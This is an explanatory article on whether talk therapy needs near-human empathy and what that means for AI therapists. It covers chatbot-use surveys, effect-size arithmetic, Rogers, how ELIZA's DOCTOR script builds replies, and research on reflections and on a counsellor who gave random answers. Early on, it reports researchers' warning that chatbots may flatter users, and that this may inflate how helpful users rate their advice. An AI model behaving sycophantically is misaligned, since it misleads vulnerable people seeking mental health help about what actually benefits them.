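# Does talk therapy need near-human empathy? What the evidence implies for AI therapists

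## Talk therapy, empathy and chatbots: the basics

Talk therapy, or psychotherapy, treats psychological distress through structured conversation rather than drugs. Psychologists, psychiatrists, counsellors and social workers practise it, usually with one client at a time, for depression, anxiety, grief and many problems that have no diagnosis. Computers entered the field in the 1960s with ELIZA, a program that turned users' statements back into questions. Computer therapy has since become a practical matter because people bring their problems to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, whether or not those systems were designed for therapy.

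One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a much higher figure, nearly a third, but it covers only adults who already use generative AI and includes coping advice and other help with mental health. Use is more common among young people. In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). About as many, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that this may reflect sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree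 with or flatter its user even when doing so is untruthful or unhelpful.

Whether the advice does them any good depends partly on what therapy requires of the helper. Some people believe therapy works only when the helper offers either full empathic understanding or passive reflection, and nothing in between (the either-or claim). Testing this claim requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

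### A course of therapy

Therapies differ a great deal, but most courses follow similar steps. The client describes what is wrong, then client and therapist agree on goals, choose activities that might help, and occasionally check whether the goals still fit. Some courses run for years, but those that researchers study tend to be short. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials, in which treatment averaged just under nine sessions.

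*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) describes a client, Mark, who was 30 and waiting tables while he tried to break into films. His siblings had careers, spouses and children, and his parents pestered him about having no steady career and no wife. A few weeks after a Christmas visit home, he began to have anxiety attacks. At the first session, he told his therapist that he felt anxious all the time and sometimes feared he was "completely falling apart". She replied that it was as if he no longer knew himself. He agreed at once and said he felt lost. His agitation gradually gave way to sadness, and he began to think aloud about the choice between acting and a steady job and a partner. Later he talked about his childhood and how little his parents had known what to make of him. His anxiety eased, and he decided to go on acting for a while. The case shows what empathic therapy can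 look like, but it is a single example that advocates of empathy picked to illustrate their point, so it can't show whether the therapy worked.

Mark's therapist drew on person-centred therapy, the approach of the American psychologist Carl Rogers, in which empathy, acceptance and genuineness are themselves the treatment. She has to understand Mark's experience from his point of view as he speaks. Rogers wanted the therapist to sense the client's private world as if it were her own, but "without ever losing the 'as if' quality" (quoted in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, Nook and Zaki, 2026). By some accounts, Elliott and colleagues note, 70% or more of Rogers's own replies addressed what the client meant rather than what the client felt, though textbooks often sum up his method as reflecting feelings.

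Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) uses exercises to test a patient's thoughts and change their behaviour. A CBT therapist would need to know different things about Mark: which thoughts come with the panic, how firmly he believes them, and what he has stopped doing for fear of another attack. They might write down a prediction ("if I go to the audition I will fall apart"), then compare it with what happens when he goes. The therapist has to get these details right, or the exercise will test the wrong thought, but it is less clear that she needs to know what it is like to be Mark.

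Psychodynamic therapy, which descends from Freud, would focus on how Mark's past led him to feel and act as he does, including in ways he is hardly aware of. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* recounts Freud's view that patients also transfer early patterns of relationship to the therapist, so a psychodynamic therapist would watch how Mark treats her as well as what he tells her. Mark's actual therapist was weak in this area. He said several times that his early relationship with his parents must have something to do with his trouble, but she was not much interested in the past and at first let it drop. She understood him well enough to steady him but missed something that turned out to matter.

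Practitioners mix these approaches freely. Perry (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, places them on a spectrum from therapies that teach skills, such as CBT, to therapies that work through the relationship with the therapist. People can also learn the skills without a therapist, by working through a book or a program. In guided self-help they get brief human support, and in unguided self-help they get none.

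### What empathy is, and who judges it

Nook and Zaki divide empathy into affect sharing, mentalizing and empathic concern. Affect sharing is feeling what another person feels, as when the therapist's own chest tightens a little while Mark describes his panic. Mentalizing is working out what he thinks and feels, for instance that he is most afraid of losing hold of who he is. Empathic concern is wanting him to be better off. The three usually occur together, but not always. A therapist can understand Mark accurately without feeling anything, or feel his panic strongly but misread its cause. In a study that Nook and Zaki cite, people reported on their experiences of empathy through the day, and a quarter of those experiences involved only one or two of the three.

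The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard distinguished between a therapist having empathy, the therapist showing it, and the client noticing it. He called these empathic resonance, expressed empathy and received empathy. When Mark said that he was falling apart, his therapist understood something about him (resonance) and put it into words (expression). His answer, "Yes! That's it", was the sign that he received it. Any of the three can be missing. She might have understood him but only nodded. She might also have said the same words out of habit, without paying attention, and Mark might have felt just as well understood.

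Perceived empathy is how well the client, or a rater, judges that the helper understands the client, regardless of what the helper actually thinks or feels. Researchers commonly measure it by having clients rate statements such as "My therapist usually sensed or realized what I was feeling", an item that appears in *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*. To measure accuracy, researchers have the therapist fill in a questionnaire as she thinks the client would, then compare her answers with the client's. Elliott and colleagues found that different measures of empathy agreed only weakly in the research they reviewed. An experiment in which users feel understood by a chatbot is therefore evidence of something different from an experiment in which a chatbot names their emotions correctly.

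Empathic ability here means how well a helper understands what another person feels and means, and shows that understanding in the reply. It comes in degrees. On an early rating scale by the psychologists Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff, listeners to session tapes judged whether a therapist's reply detracted from what the client had said, was interchangeable with it, or added to it. If Mark's therapist had told him that all actors get nervous, her reply would have detracted from what he said. "You feel anxious all the time" would have been interchangeable with it. She actually told him that he seemed not to know himself any more, which added something he had not yet said. The last two replies are empathic reflections, which tell the client what the helper takes them to mean. Elliott (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, calls such reflections central to person-centred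 therapy.

A working relationship takes more than a good understanding of the client. The psychologist Edward Bordin introduced the idea of the working alliance, which consists of the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. *Practitioners’ experience of the working alliance in a blended cognitive–behavioural therapy intervention* describes the bond in terms of liking, trust and respect, and stresses that the client helps to choose the tasks. Mark's bond with his therapist seems to have been sound from early on, but for some sessions they disagreed about one task, talking about his parents. Bordin wrote of an alliance with a "change agent", and *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* takes this phrase as a reason to apply the idea to software. A person can easily enough agree with a program's goals and tasks, but it is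 harder to say what it means to have a bond with one.

### Reading an effect size

Suppose 100 people with depression start at 16 points on a questionnaire where higher scores mean worse symptoms. Half of them, chosen at random, get eight weeks of therapy and end at 10 on average. The other half get nothing yet, which makes them a waiting-list control, and end at 14. Within each group the scores spread around the average with a standard deviation of 6 points. The effect size d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations:

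d = (14 − 10) / 6 = 0.67

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is now better off than about three quarters of the people still waiting. The effect size g is d corrected for small samples, though the correction makes little difference in a trial of this size (g = 0.66). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The other common figure, r, measures how closely two things vary together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. In the same trial, the correlation between getting therapy and having a lower final score is about .32. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in final scores that is associated with treatment, here about 10%. An r that looks small can correspond to a moderate d. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) converts a correlation of .28 between therapists' empathy and clients'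 outcomes into a d of .58. This conversion is only arithmetic, so it doesn't show that empathy causes better outcomes.

Now suppose that, instead of waiting, the other 50 people spend an hour a week with a friendly listener who teaches them no techniques, and they end at 12. A comparison group that gets another activity or treatment like this is called an active control. The treated group still ends at 10, so the therapy has helped them as much as before, but d has fallen to 0.33.

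Something like this happens in real trials. Cuijpers and colleagues found an effect of g = 0.95 for therapy against waiting lists and 0.63 against care as usual, the help people would ordinarily have got. The treated groups improved by about the same amount in both sets of trials, but the comparison groups improved by 0.37 standard deviations on waiting lists and by 0.64 under usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues favour the explanation that people on a waiting list put off dealing with their problems themselves because they expect treatment. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* adds that waiting may also do some harm, as a nocebo, the opposite of a placebo.

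Usual care is a tougher comparison than a waiting list, but it is not an active control, because it need not offer the regular attention and hope that come with seeing a helper. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarises a review that found the largest treatment effects in trials with waiting lists or usual care, and the smallest in trials with active controls. If a chatbot beats a waiting list, the trial shows that it is better than waiting, but not whether sympathetic company or a decent workbook would have done as well.

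The results of human therapists also provide a benchmark for chatbots. In the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled, about 39% of people in therapy saw their depressive symptoms fall by half or more, against 17% in the comparison groups. The overall effect was g = 0.77, and adjusting for trials that probably went unpublished reduced it to 0.43. Therapy helps, but even with a trained human supporting them, most people in these trials did not see their symptoms fall by half.

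### Rule-based and generative chatbots

A rule-based chatbot uses keywords or a decision tree to pick replies that people wrote in advance. The version of Woebot that researchers first tested on college students was rule-based. It took users through CBT strategies, which *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* lists as education about symptoms, questioning unhelpful thoughts, and planning worthwhile activities. Any understanding in such a program's replies comes from the people who wrote them, so a user whose problem they did not foresee gets a reply written for a different one. A generative chatbot composes its replies with a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. ChatGPT is a generative chatbot made for general use, while Therabot, from a laboratory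 at Dartmouth College, was made for therapy. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that generative systems converse more naturally and can fit a reply to what the person has just written, but their makers cannot fully control what they produce or see why they produced it.

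## The claim that therapy needs either full understanding or none

The either-or claim combines two ideas with different origins. The first, that a helper must understand the client from the inside, comes from Carl Rogers and, later, from critics of computer therapy. The second, that listening and reflecting are enough, comes from a popular caricature of Rogers and from ELIZA, the program that automated the caricature. Nobody seems to have defended both ideas together in print. The claim is a reconstruction of what people say informally about AI therapists, so it helps to start with the original arguments behind each idea.

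### Rogers's six conditions

Rogers set out his position in *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change* (1957). He proposed that a client will change for the better if six conditions hold for long enough:

1. The client and the therapist are in psychological contact, meaning that each makes some difference to the other's experience.
2. The client is vulnerable or anxious, because their experience does not match their picture of themselves.
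3. The therapist is genuine in the relationship.
4. The therapist accepts the client without conditions.
5. The therapist understands the client's experience from the client's point of view and tries to convey this.
6. The client notices the acceptance and the understanding, at least to a minimal degree.

Rogers thought these conditions were enough, and that nothing else was necessary in any school of therapy. Techniques mattered only as ways of conveying the therapist's acceptance and understanding. He applied this to his own technique too, noting that a therapist can reflect a client's feelings in a way that shows she has not understood them. So Rogers is a poor authority for passive reflection, because on his theory a reflection without understanding has no value.

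Rogers also gives little support to the idea that understanding must be all or nothing. Although he called all six of his conditions necessary, in the same paper he treated only the first as all or nothing. The other five come in degrees, and he predicted that the more fully a relationship meets them, the more the client will change. By that prediction, a therapist who understands half of what Mark means should do him some good, though less than one who understands most of it. Rogers offered all of this as hypotheses drawn from clinical experience and left the testing to later research.

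### How ELIZA makes a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to hold typed conversations in ordinary English. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a general program for taking sentences apart and rearranging them. A script called DOCTOR, which listed keywords, templates and replies, made the program sound like a therapist. Weizenbaum printed the script at the end of the paper, so anyone can work out by hand what the program would have answered.

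Suppose that Mark, the struggling actor, had typed: "At Christmas my father asked my brother about his job, and then he asked me if I needed money." ELIZA would have gone through these steps:

1. It reads from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords, some of which outrank others. It finds "my", which has a rank of 2. It also swaps pronouns as it reads, so "my father" becomes "your father".
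2. It reaches the comma. Because it has already found a keyword, it deletes everything that follows, including the question about money.
3. It tries the templates (decomposition rules) that belong to "my". The first one looks for "your" with a family word somewhere after it. This fits, and it splits the text into "at Christmas", "your", "father" and "asked your brother about his job".
4. It builds a reply from the list (of reassembly rules) attached to that template. The first reply on the list is fixed: "Tell me more about your family."

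The program uses the replies on each list in turn to avoid repeating itself. The next time a sentence matched this template, the program would print "Who else in your family" followed by the last piece of the user's sentence. Here it would have printed "Who else in your family asked your brother about his job", which is grammatical but irrelevant.

The comma affects the program's reply more than anything Mark feels. Without it, the program would have kept the whole sentence and found "if", which outranks "my". It would then have asked Mark if he thought it was likely that he needed money, which is nearly insulting. Either way, the program has no information about fathers, jobs or shame. Its script only tags "father" as a family word, and it would not have given the family replies if Mark had said "parents", because that word has no such tag.

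When ELIZA finds no keyword, it usually prints a stock prompt such as "Please go on", but sometimes it prints a sentence it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program stores a reworked copy of the user's sentence. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she says that her father is afraid of everybody, and then types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA finds no keyword, so it prints the oldest sentence in its store, a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. It looks like the sharpest remark in the conversation because it seems to link two men in her life.

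Weizenbaum gave the program a therapist's role because a therapist, unlike most people in a conversation, can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient describes a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Because of that assumption, the patient still feels heard, and then credits the listener with knowledge and insight the listener may not have.

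The illusion had limits. According to Weizenbaum, an odd reply may at first make the speaker think more highly of the listener, because the speaker invents a clever reason for it. But if the speaker has to invent too many such reasons, their whole image of the listener can collapse. Vague replies therefore have an advantage, because they contain little that could be shown to be wrong.

The podcast 99% Invisible retells Weizenbaum's story that his secretary asked him to leave the room after two or three exchanges with his program, ELIZA. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes a visiting computer scientist, Yershov, who typed that he was tired of being away from home. When the program told him to talk about his family, he confided his worries about his wife and children while others watched, although he knew it was a machine. These stories suggest that people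 will open up to a program that understands nothing. They are weak evidence that reflecting people's words back to them works as therapy, since nobody measured whether the secretary or Yershov felt better a week later.

### Colby's proposal and Weizenbaum's objection

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist and a friend of Weizenbaum's, had worked at a large, underfunded state hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month, and he saw computers as a way to reach them. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed a program that would talk with patients by typewriter. In a passage that EMHIC Global quotes, they wrote that one computer could serve several hundred patients an hour, and that the human therapist would help design and run the system rather than be replaced by it.

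Colby thought therapy involved more than reflection. He and his co-authors described the human therapist as an information processor who decides what to say by rough rules, and they hoped to put more of those rules into the program. Reflecting was what a computer could manage in 1966. Colby later wrote a program called Overcoming Depression, and in *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program* he still described himself as a psychiatrist who wanted computers to conduct psychotherapy, by then cognitive therapy. In an interview clip that 99% Invisible replays, he said that many therapists insist change requires "a live, warm human body", which he called an opinion rather than a fact.

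In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he had thought it essential for a helper to "participate in the other's experience of those problems" and to come to understand them largely through empathy. It had not occurred to him that a practising psychiatrist would want to replace this with technique, and he was appalled. His view is the nearest thing to a source for the claim that therapy needs full understanding, but he presents it more as a conviction than a finding. He cites no comparison between helpers who shared their clients' experience and helpers who did not.

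The book contains a second objection, which people often run together with the first. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reviewed the book and could not see what was wrong with computer therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked at what price. He feared that patients of a machine would learn to see themselves as mere objects. That objection would stand even if every trial of computer therapy succeeded, so it has no bearing on how much empathy therapy needs in order to work. (Colby had already turned the charge around. In 1967 he wrote that it was dehumanising to herd thousands of patients into hospitals, and that computers might help to undo the damage.)

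Weizenbaum's first objection bears on the question, but it goes further than the either-or claim, because it applies to an AI therapist however capable it is. In the same reply to McCarthy, he says he sees no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but that its intelligence will always be alien in some human matters because it does not grow up as a human being does. A chatbot that named Mark's feelings perfectly would still not have shared them. Someone who says that today's chatbots do badly because they understand only partly, and that much better ones might do well, is making a different argument.

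In an earlier paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum argued that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines ever understand each other absolutely. If that is right, "full" understanding can only mean as much as a perceptive person manages, and planning Mark's week may require a quite different amount than helping him with his grief about his father.

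### The argument, with its missing premises

Set out in steps, the either-or claim comes to this:

1. Therapy helps in only two ways: either the helper understands the client, or the client works things out aloud while the helper listens.
2. Understanding helps only when it is about as deep as a person can manage.
3. Listening and reflecting help only if the helper adds nothing.
4. A helper that understands in part will act on what it thinks it has understood.
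5. When it does so, it misleads or disappoints the client, and this does more harm than its correct replies do good.
6. Empathic ability is a single quantity that every part of therapy needs to the same degree.
7. Therefore a conversational AI of middling ability will help nobody, or will do harm.

People who hold the view usually state the first three premises and leave the next three unstated, but the argument depends mostly on the unstated ones. In particular, if a helper that only partly understood people did not mislead or disappoint them, we would have no reason to expect it to do worse than a helper with no understanding at all.

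A helper that only partly understands also won't necessarily act on what it thinks it has understood. If it can tell when it is unsure, it can always say "Please go on". It would then do about as well as ELIZA on the sentences it could not follow, and better on the ones it could. Partial understanding therefore causes the harm only when combined with overconfidence. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that noticing a misunderstanding often takes the understanding that is missing. Someone who hears Mark's sentence as a complaint about money, for example, may not feel unsure about it.

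The first premise leaves out practising exercises, keeping to a plan and having someone correct a mistaken belief, none of which is obviously a case of being deeply understood or of thinking aloud. Someone could stretch "the client works things out" to cover all three, but then the helper is no longer passive, because it is teaching and prompting, and it may need to understand something about the client to do either well.

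### One sentence, five replies

Mark's sentence shows how these premises work in practice. Suppose that what hurt him was the contrast: his father treated his brother as a man with a job and treated him as a man with a problem. Mark has not said this, and may not yet have put it to himself. Here are five replies he might get:

- ELIZA: "Tell me more about your family."
- A paraphrase: "He asked your brother about his job, but he asked you whether you needed money."
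- A wrong guess: "It sounds as if money is a real worry at the moment."
- An accurate guess: "It's as if he doesn't think of acting as a job."
- A CBT question: "What went through your mind when he asked you that?"

ELIZA's reply might well lead Mark to talk about his father. But Mark would be doing all the thinking, and the program would have given the same reply if he had typed that his father taught his brother to swim. The paraphrase takes a little more ability, because the helper has to keep both halves of the sentence and see that they are connected. It adds no new content, though the "but" makes the contrast easier for Mark to notice.

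In the either-or claim, "understanding" means making the accurate guess, which adds something true that Mark left out. That guess also requires knowing things that are not in the sentence: that Mark acts for a living or is trying to, that his parents disapprove, and that people can offer money in a way that belittles someone.

The wrong guess is the reply to expect from a helper who partly understands. It is based on a word in the sentence and a feeling that often goes with that word. What happens next depends on Mark and on how firmly the helper makes the guess. He might say, "No, it isn't the money", which brings him closer to saying what it is and teaches the helper something. If he sees the helper as an authority, he might go along with the guess and spend the next ten minutes talking about his rent. Or he might decide that nobody understands and stop.

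Weizenbaum had already seen why ELIZA could not achieve the first of these outcomes. The DOCTOR script concealed the program's lack of understanding. He argued that a program would have to reveal its misunderstandings to communicate well, so that the person could supply what it lacked. A tentative wrong guess reveals a misunderstanding, but a confident one may not if the client is too polite or too tired to object.

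Some invented numbers show how much depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a neutral reply, like ELIZA's, be worth 0. Let an accurate guess be worth 1, and let a wrong guess cost *c*. A helper who always guesses, and is right with probability *p*, gets on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

which is better than 0 only if *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). If Mark corrects mistakes easily, *c* might be one third, and the helper needs to be right only a quarter of the time to beat ELIZA. If a wrong guess costs three times what an accurate one gains, the helper needs to be right three quarters of the time. A helper who is right half the time averages +0.33 in the first case and −1 in the second. So the same middling ability can be useful or harmful, and nobody can tell which from the ability alone.

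The helper needs some understanding to ask the CBT question, but not full understanding. They don't have to know why the father's remark hurt, because the question lets Mark explain. But they do have to pick out the right moment, which ELIZA had deleted, and point Mark towards a thought he can examine.

A defender might answer that this only delays the need for understanding. Mark could say, "That he thinks I'm a failure", and the helper must then find a fair way to test that thought, which is harder than asking for it. Mark could ask his father directly, but that might be a terrible idea. Trials of exercises with and without a skilled helper can partly show how much a helper must understand to do this.

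### Four possible curves

If we plot the benefit of therapy against the helper's empathic ability, these arguments suggest four different curves.

The first is a steady rise, which is what Rogers predicted in 1957. More understanding helps more, and no level of it is useless.

The second is a threshold, below which understanding makes no difference and above which the therapy works. If the threshold is near the top of the human range, chatbots with middling understanding will be no use. If it is low, closer to the "minimal degree" in Rogers's sixth condition, a helper could reach it easily and would gain little from understanding more.

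The third possibility is a dip in the middle, which is what the either-or claim amounts to. A helper with no understanding does some good by listening, one with partial understanding does less good or does harm, and one with full understanding does the most good. The arithmetic above gives a dip when wrong guesses are harmful and the helper does not know when to hold back. Another possible reason to take the dip seriously is that ELIZA's users could read what they liked into its vague replies, and more specific replies would have left them less room to do so.

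The fourth is a family of curves, because the need for empathy may differ by task. This fits Weizenbaum's 1967 argument. Helping someone keep a diary of activities might take very little understanding, while helping them talk about a dead parent might take a lot.

| Curve | Expected among human therapists | Expected among chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Clients of more empathic therapists do better, across the whole range and in every kind of therapy | A middling chatbot beats one that only reflects, and a more able one beats both |
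| Threshold | Empathy makes a difference around one level and little elsewhere | Chatbots below the level do no better than each other; those above it do clearly better |
| Dip in the middle | A therapist who often misreads clients does worse than a quiet listener | A middling chatbot does worse than one that only reflects, and perhaps worse than no help |
| Differs by task | Empathy predicts outcomes more strongly in some therapies than in others | A middling chatbot does well at exercises and badly where the relationship is the treatment |

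Some evidence fits more than one of these curves. A finding that clients of more empathic therapists improve more would fit a steady rise. It would also fit a dip if nearly all trained therapists are past the bottom, because researchers would then see only the rising part of the curve. The best evidence for or against a dip would come from comparing a program that only reflects what users say with one that tries to interpret it, with similar users and the same outcome measure. Some trials have come close by using ELIZA as the comparison. But newer chatbots usually differ from older ones in fluency, memory and general knowledge as well as in empathy, so if they do better, empathy may not be the reason.

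It also matters which kind of empathy the horizontal axis shows. ELIZA understood nothing, so it belongs at the far left if the axis shows accuracy, but it might belong somewhere in the middle if the axis shows perceived empathy, because some of its users felt understood. A study could find a dip with one measure and a steady rise with the other.

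## What listening and reflecting do by themselves

Nobody tested whether ELIZA's users got better, but psychologists have tested whether people get better after talking to a human listener or just writing on paper. Their results help test the passive half of the either-or claim, that listening and reflecting help even if the helper adds nothing.

Suppose Mark tells someone about Christmas. He has to put into words what may so far have been a tight stomach and a few images of his father's face. That alone might help him, and he could do it without a listener. When he then hears the listener tell his story back, he may notice something he missed while telling it, but this requires a listener who can keep track of what he said. If the listener gets it slightly wrong, correcting them may bring him closer to what he meant, as long as they accept the correction.

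### Writing with no listener

In expressive writing, people write about a painful personal matter without worrying about spelling or grammar, and usually nobody replies. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) traces the method to a 1986 experiment by Pennebaker and Beall. College students wrote in three sessions about either a traumatic event or a neutral topic, and those who wrote about the trauma reported fewer visits to the doctor afterwards. In most later studies, people wrote for 20 minutes on three consecutive days, while the comparison group described something trivial, such as the room they were sitting in.

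Psychologists have several explanations for why this might help, none of which requires a reader. Holding back thoughts and feelings may be a strain, so expressing them brings relief. Repeatedly facing a painful memory may reduce the distress it causes. Or the writer may organize jumbled memories into a coherent story, which would fit Pennebaker's finding that people who used words like "because" and "realize" benefited most.

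The estimated benefit of expressive writing has shrunk as studies have accumulated. In 1998, Smyth pooled 13 studies of healthy people and found an effect of d = 0.49, comparable to other psychological treatments. In 2006, Frattaroli pooled 146 studies and found 0.15. Reinhold and colleagues looked only at depressive symptoms, in 39 trials of physically healthy adults without post-traumatic stress disorder, and found no significant long-term effect. A 2023 review by Guo, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, put the effect on anxiety, depression and stress at 0.12, and it appeared only after a delay. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* is more favourable, at least for depressive and post-traumatic symptoms, though anxiety responded less.

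An hour of writing is a very small treatment, though, and many of the people in these trials were not ill, so they had few symptoms to reduce. Reinhold and colleagues found larger effects when people wrote in more sessions or on a more specific topic. Van Emmerik and colleagues pooled nine studies in which trained therapists ran writing treatments for people with PTSD, and found a much larger effect (g = 0.81). The therapists' feedback may explain the difference, or people with PTSD may have more to gain. Frattaroli had found that people with a history of trauma gained no more from expressive writing than others did, which slightly favours the first explanation.

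### Counting reflections

Researchers can also count how often a human therapist reflects what the client says. Observers sort the therapist's remarks in recorded sessions into types, such as questions and reflections, and compare the number of reflections with how the client does. In the 2023 review, Elliott and four colleagues pooled 214 results of this kind from 43 samples, covering 2,710 clients and at least 573 therapists. The most common treatment was motivational interviewing, in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for changing, and the most common problem was misuse of alcohol or drugs.

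The studies measured benefit in several ways, from the client's next remark to symptoms after therapy ended. The confidence interval in the last column gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| What the researchers compared with reflections | Effects | Mean correlation (r) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client said next | 82 | −.01 | −.13 to .10 |
| The client's rating of particular reflections, on hearing the recording | 42 | .04 | −.19 to .27 |
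| How productively the client talked over the session | 12 | .14 | −.08 to .35 |
| Ratings after the session | 11 | .01 | −.27 to .29 |
| Outcome after therapy | 67 | .03 | −.06 to .13 |

A correlation of .03 means that the rate of reflections accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in outcomes. The .14 correlation is larger but still not significant, and causation could run the other way, since a client who talks productively gives the therapist more to reflect. Neither the therapist's experience nor the type of therapy made a difference. In an older tally of 14 studies, eight found no association between reflections and outcome, five found a negative one, and one found a positive one.

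In Elliott's review, therapists who reflect more don't get noticeably better results, but there are reasons to be careful with this finding. When a study reported only that a correlation was not significant, Elliott's team entered it as zero, which pulls the average towards zero. Therapists may also reflect more when a client is stuck, so reflections could help even if they don't correlate with better results, much as painkillers can help even though people who take more of them tend to be in more pain. No study in this set compared therapy with reflections to therapy without any, so we can't tell from the review what would happen if a therapist stopped reflecting altogether.

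The main limitation is that Elliott's team deliberately chose to count a reply as an empathic reflection if the therapist means it to convey understanding, whether or not it succeeds. "It sounds as if money is a real worry at the moment" therefore counts as much as "It's as if he doesn't think of acting as a job". They use the word "empathy" for how well the therapist conveys understanding, and overall ratings of a therapist's empathy do go with better outcomes. But they found no quantitative research on how skilfully therapists deliver the reflections themselves.

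Some studies in the review distinguished simple reflections, which restate what the client said, from complex ones, which guess at something the client left out. Both had correlations around zero. This bears on the premise that a listener should add nothing. If adding to the client's words did serious harm whenever the therapist lacked deep understanding, ordinary therapists' complex reflections should have done worse than their simple ones. Elliott's team suggest that more speculation may give the therapist more chances to be wrong. Among trained therapists, the benefits of good guesses and the harm from bad ones may roughly cancel out, or neither may matter much.

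Summaries (r = .15) and reflections of the client's own wish to change (r = .12) were the only types of reflection that looked slightly promising, and neither result was significant. Both types require the therapist to choose from what the client has said, so they are not entirely passive.

### A reflection that worked and one that failed

Conversation analysts study transcripts that record every pause, sigh and nod, and their work suggests why a simple count misses so much. Elliott's team describe research by Muntigl and colleagues, which found that empathy in therapy tends to unfold over three turns. The client describes a problem and shows how they feel about it, the therapist says what they think the client means, and the client confirms or rejects that interpretation.

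Paula, a client who did well in emotion-focused therapy, gives an example of each ending. Near the end of her treatment, she told her therapist that she had begun to stand up for herself instead of withdrawing. She worried about overdoing it but thought it was coming along all right, and she nodded slowly as she said this. The therapist nodded with her and, without a pause, summed up what she had said as a healthy balance between taking control and being too aggressive, adding that Paula was not "turning off everyone you meet". Paula began agreeing before the therapist had finished.

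In an earlier session, the therapist had tried something more ambitious, guessing at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula said nothing at first. She breathed in deeply, sighed, and stayed silent for another 8.8 seconds before saying "no" and beginning her own explanation. Elliott's team describe this as a small rupture in the relationship and think a therapist trained in this kind of analysis would probably have noticed the disagreement at the first silence and sigh.

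The meta-analysis counts each of these replies as one reflection, but they differ partly in accuracy and partly in how far the therapist went beyond Paula's own words. Elliott's team conclude from the wider set of transcripts that therapists should be more tentative the further a reflection strays from what the client said, and should treat lukewarm agreement as a sign that they missed something.

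But the failed reply still helped, because in rejecting it Paula went on to say what she did mean. This is the third part of the mechanism, and it involved a moment of friction for the therapist. It also depended on Paula being willing to say no and on the therapist listening when she did. Saying less could also have gone wrong. The conversation analysts note that if a therapist only nods after a client describes a problem, the client may take it as too little.

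### Replies with no understanding behind them

If therapy works mainly through the client's own efforts, what the listener says may hardly matter. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 1959) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this, although it was designed to study how people make sense of what they hear, not therapy. Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist, recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that a psychiatry department was exploring alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student described a personal problem over an intercom to a "counsellor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the line and recorded his thoughts about it in private. The counsellor was an experimenter who took the answers from a list that Garfinkel had drawn up in advance using a table of random numbers.

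All ten students got through their questions without difficulty and afterwards spoke of the advice they had received. When two answers conflicted, they assumed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or changed his mind, or that they had phrased the question badly. Some suspected a trick, but they usually stopped doubting when an answer made sense to them. When Garfinkel told them the truth, they were surprised by how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

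Garfinkel printed two of the sessions in full. In one, a Jewish student asked about dating a gentile girl, which his father seemed to dislike. In the other, a physics student with poor grades asked whether to change his major. Both students received the same first nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. The first student took this as advice to talk to his father, and thought that the counsellor's answers as a whole were helpful and showed concern for his situation. He was surprised several times, and usually thought this was because the counsellor didn't know his family.

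The physics student fared worse. The counsellor told him that he could improve his study habits and get his degree, then a few questions later that he could do neither. He didn't object to the contradiction. He asked whether he should leave college, got a yes, and concluded that it would be foolish to keep working towards a degree. Yet he also described the session quite accurately, as asking yourself questions, answering yes or no, and thinking out why the answer might hold.

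People can feel understood, and do some real thinking, while talking to someone who is paying no attention to them. Nobody knows whether this helped the students, because Garfinkel had no comparison group and did not measure their distress. He shows more clearly that the answers themselves can be dangerous. The counsellor told the physics student to quit by giving a random "yes", when saying only "Please go on" would have left him to reach his own conclusion.

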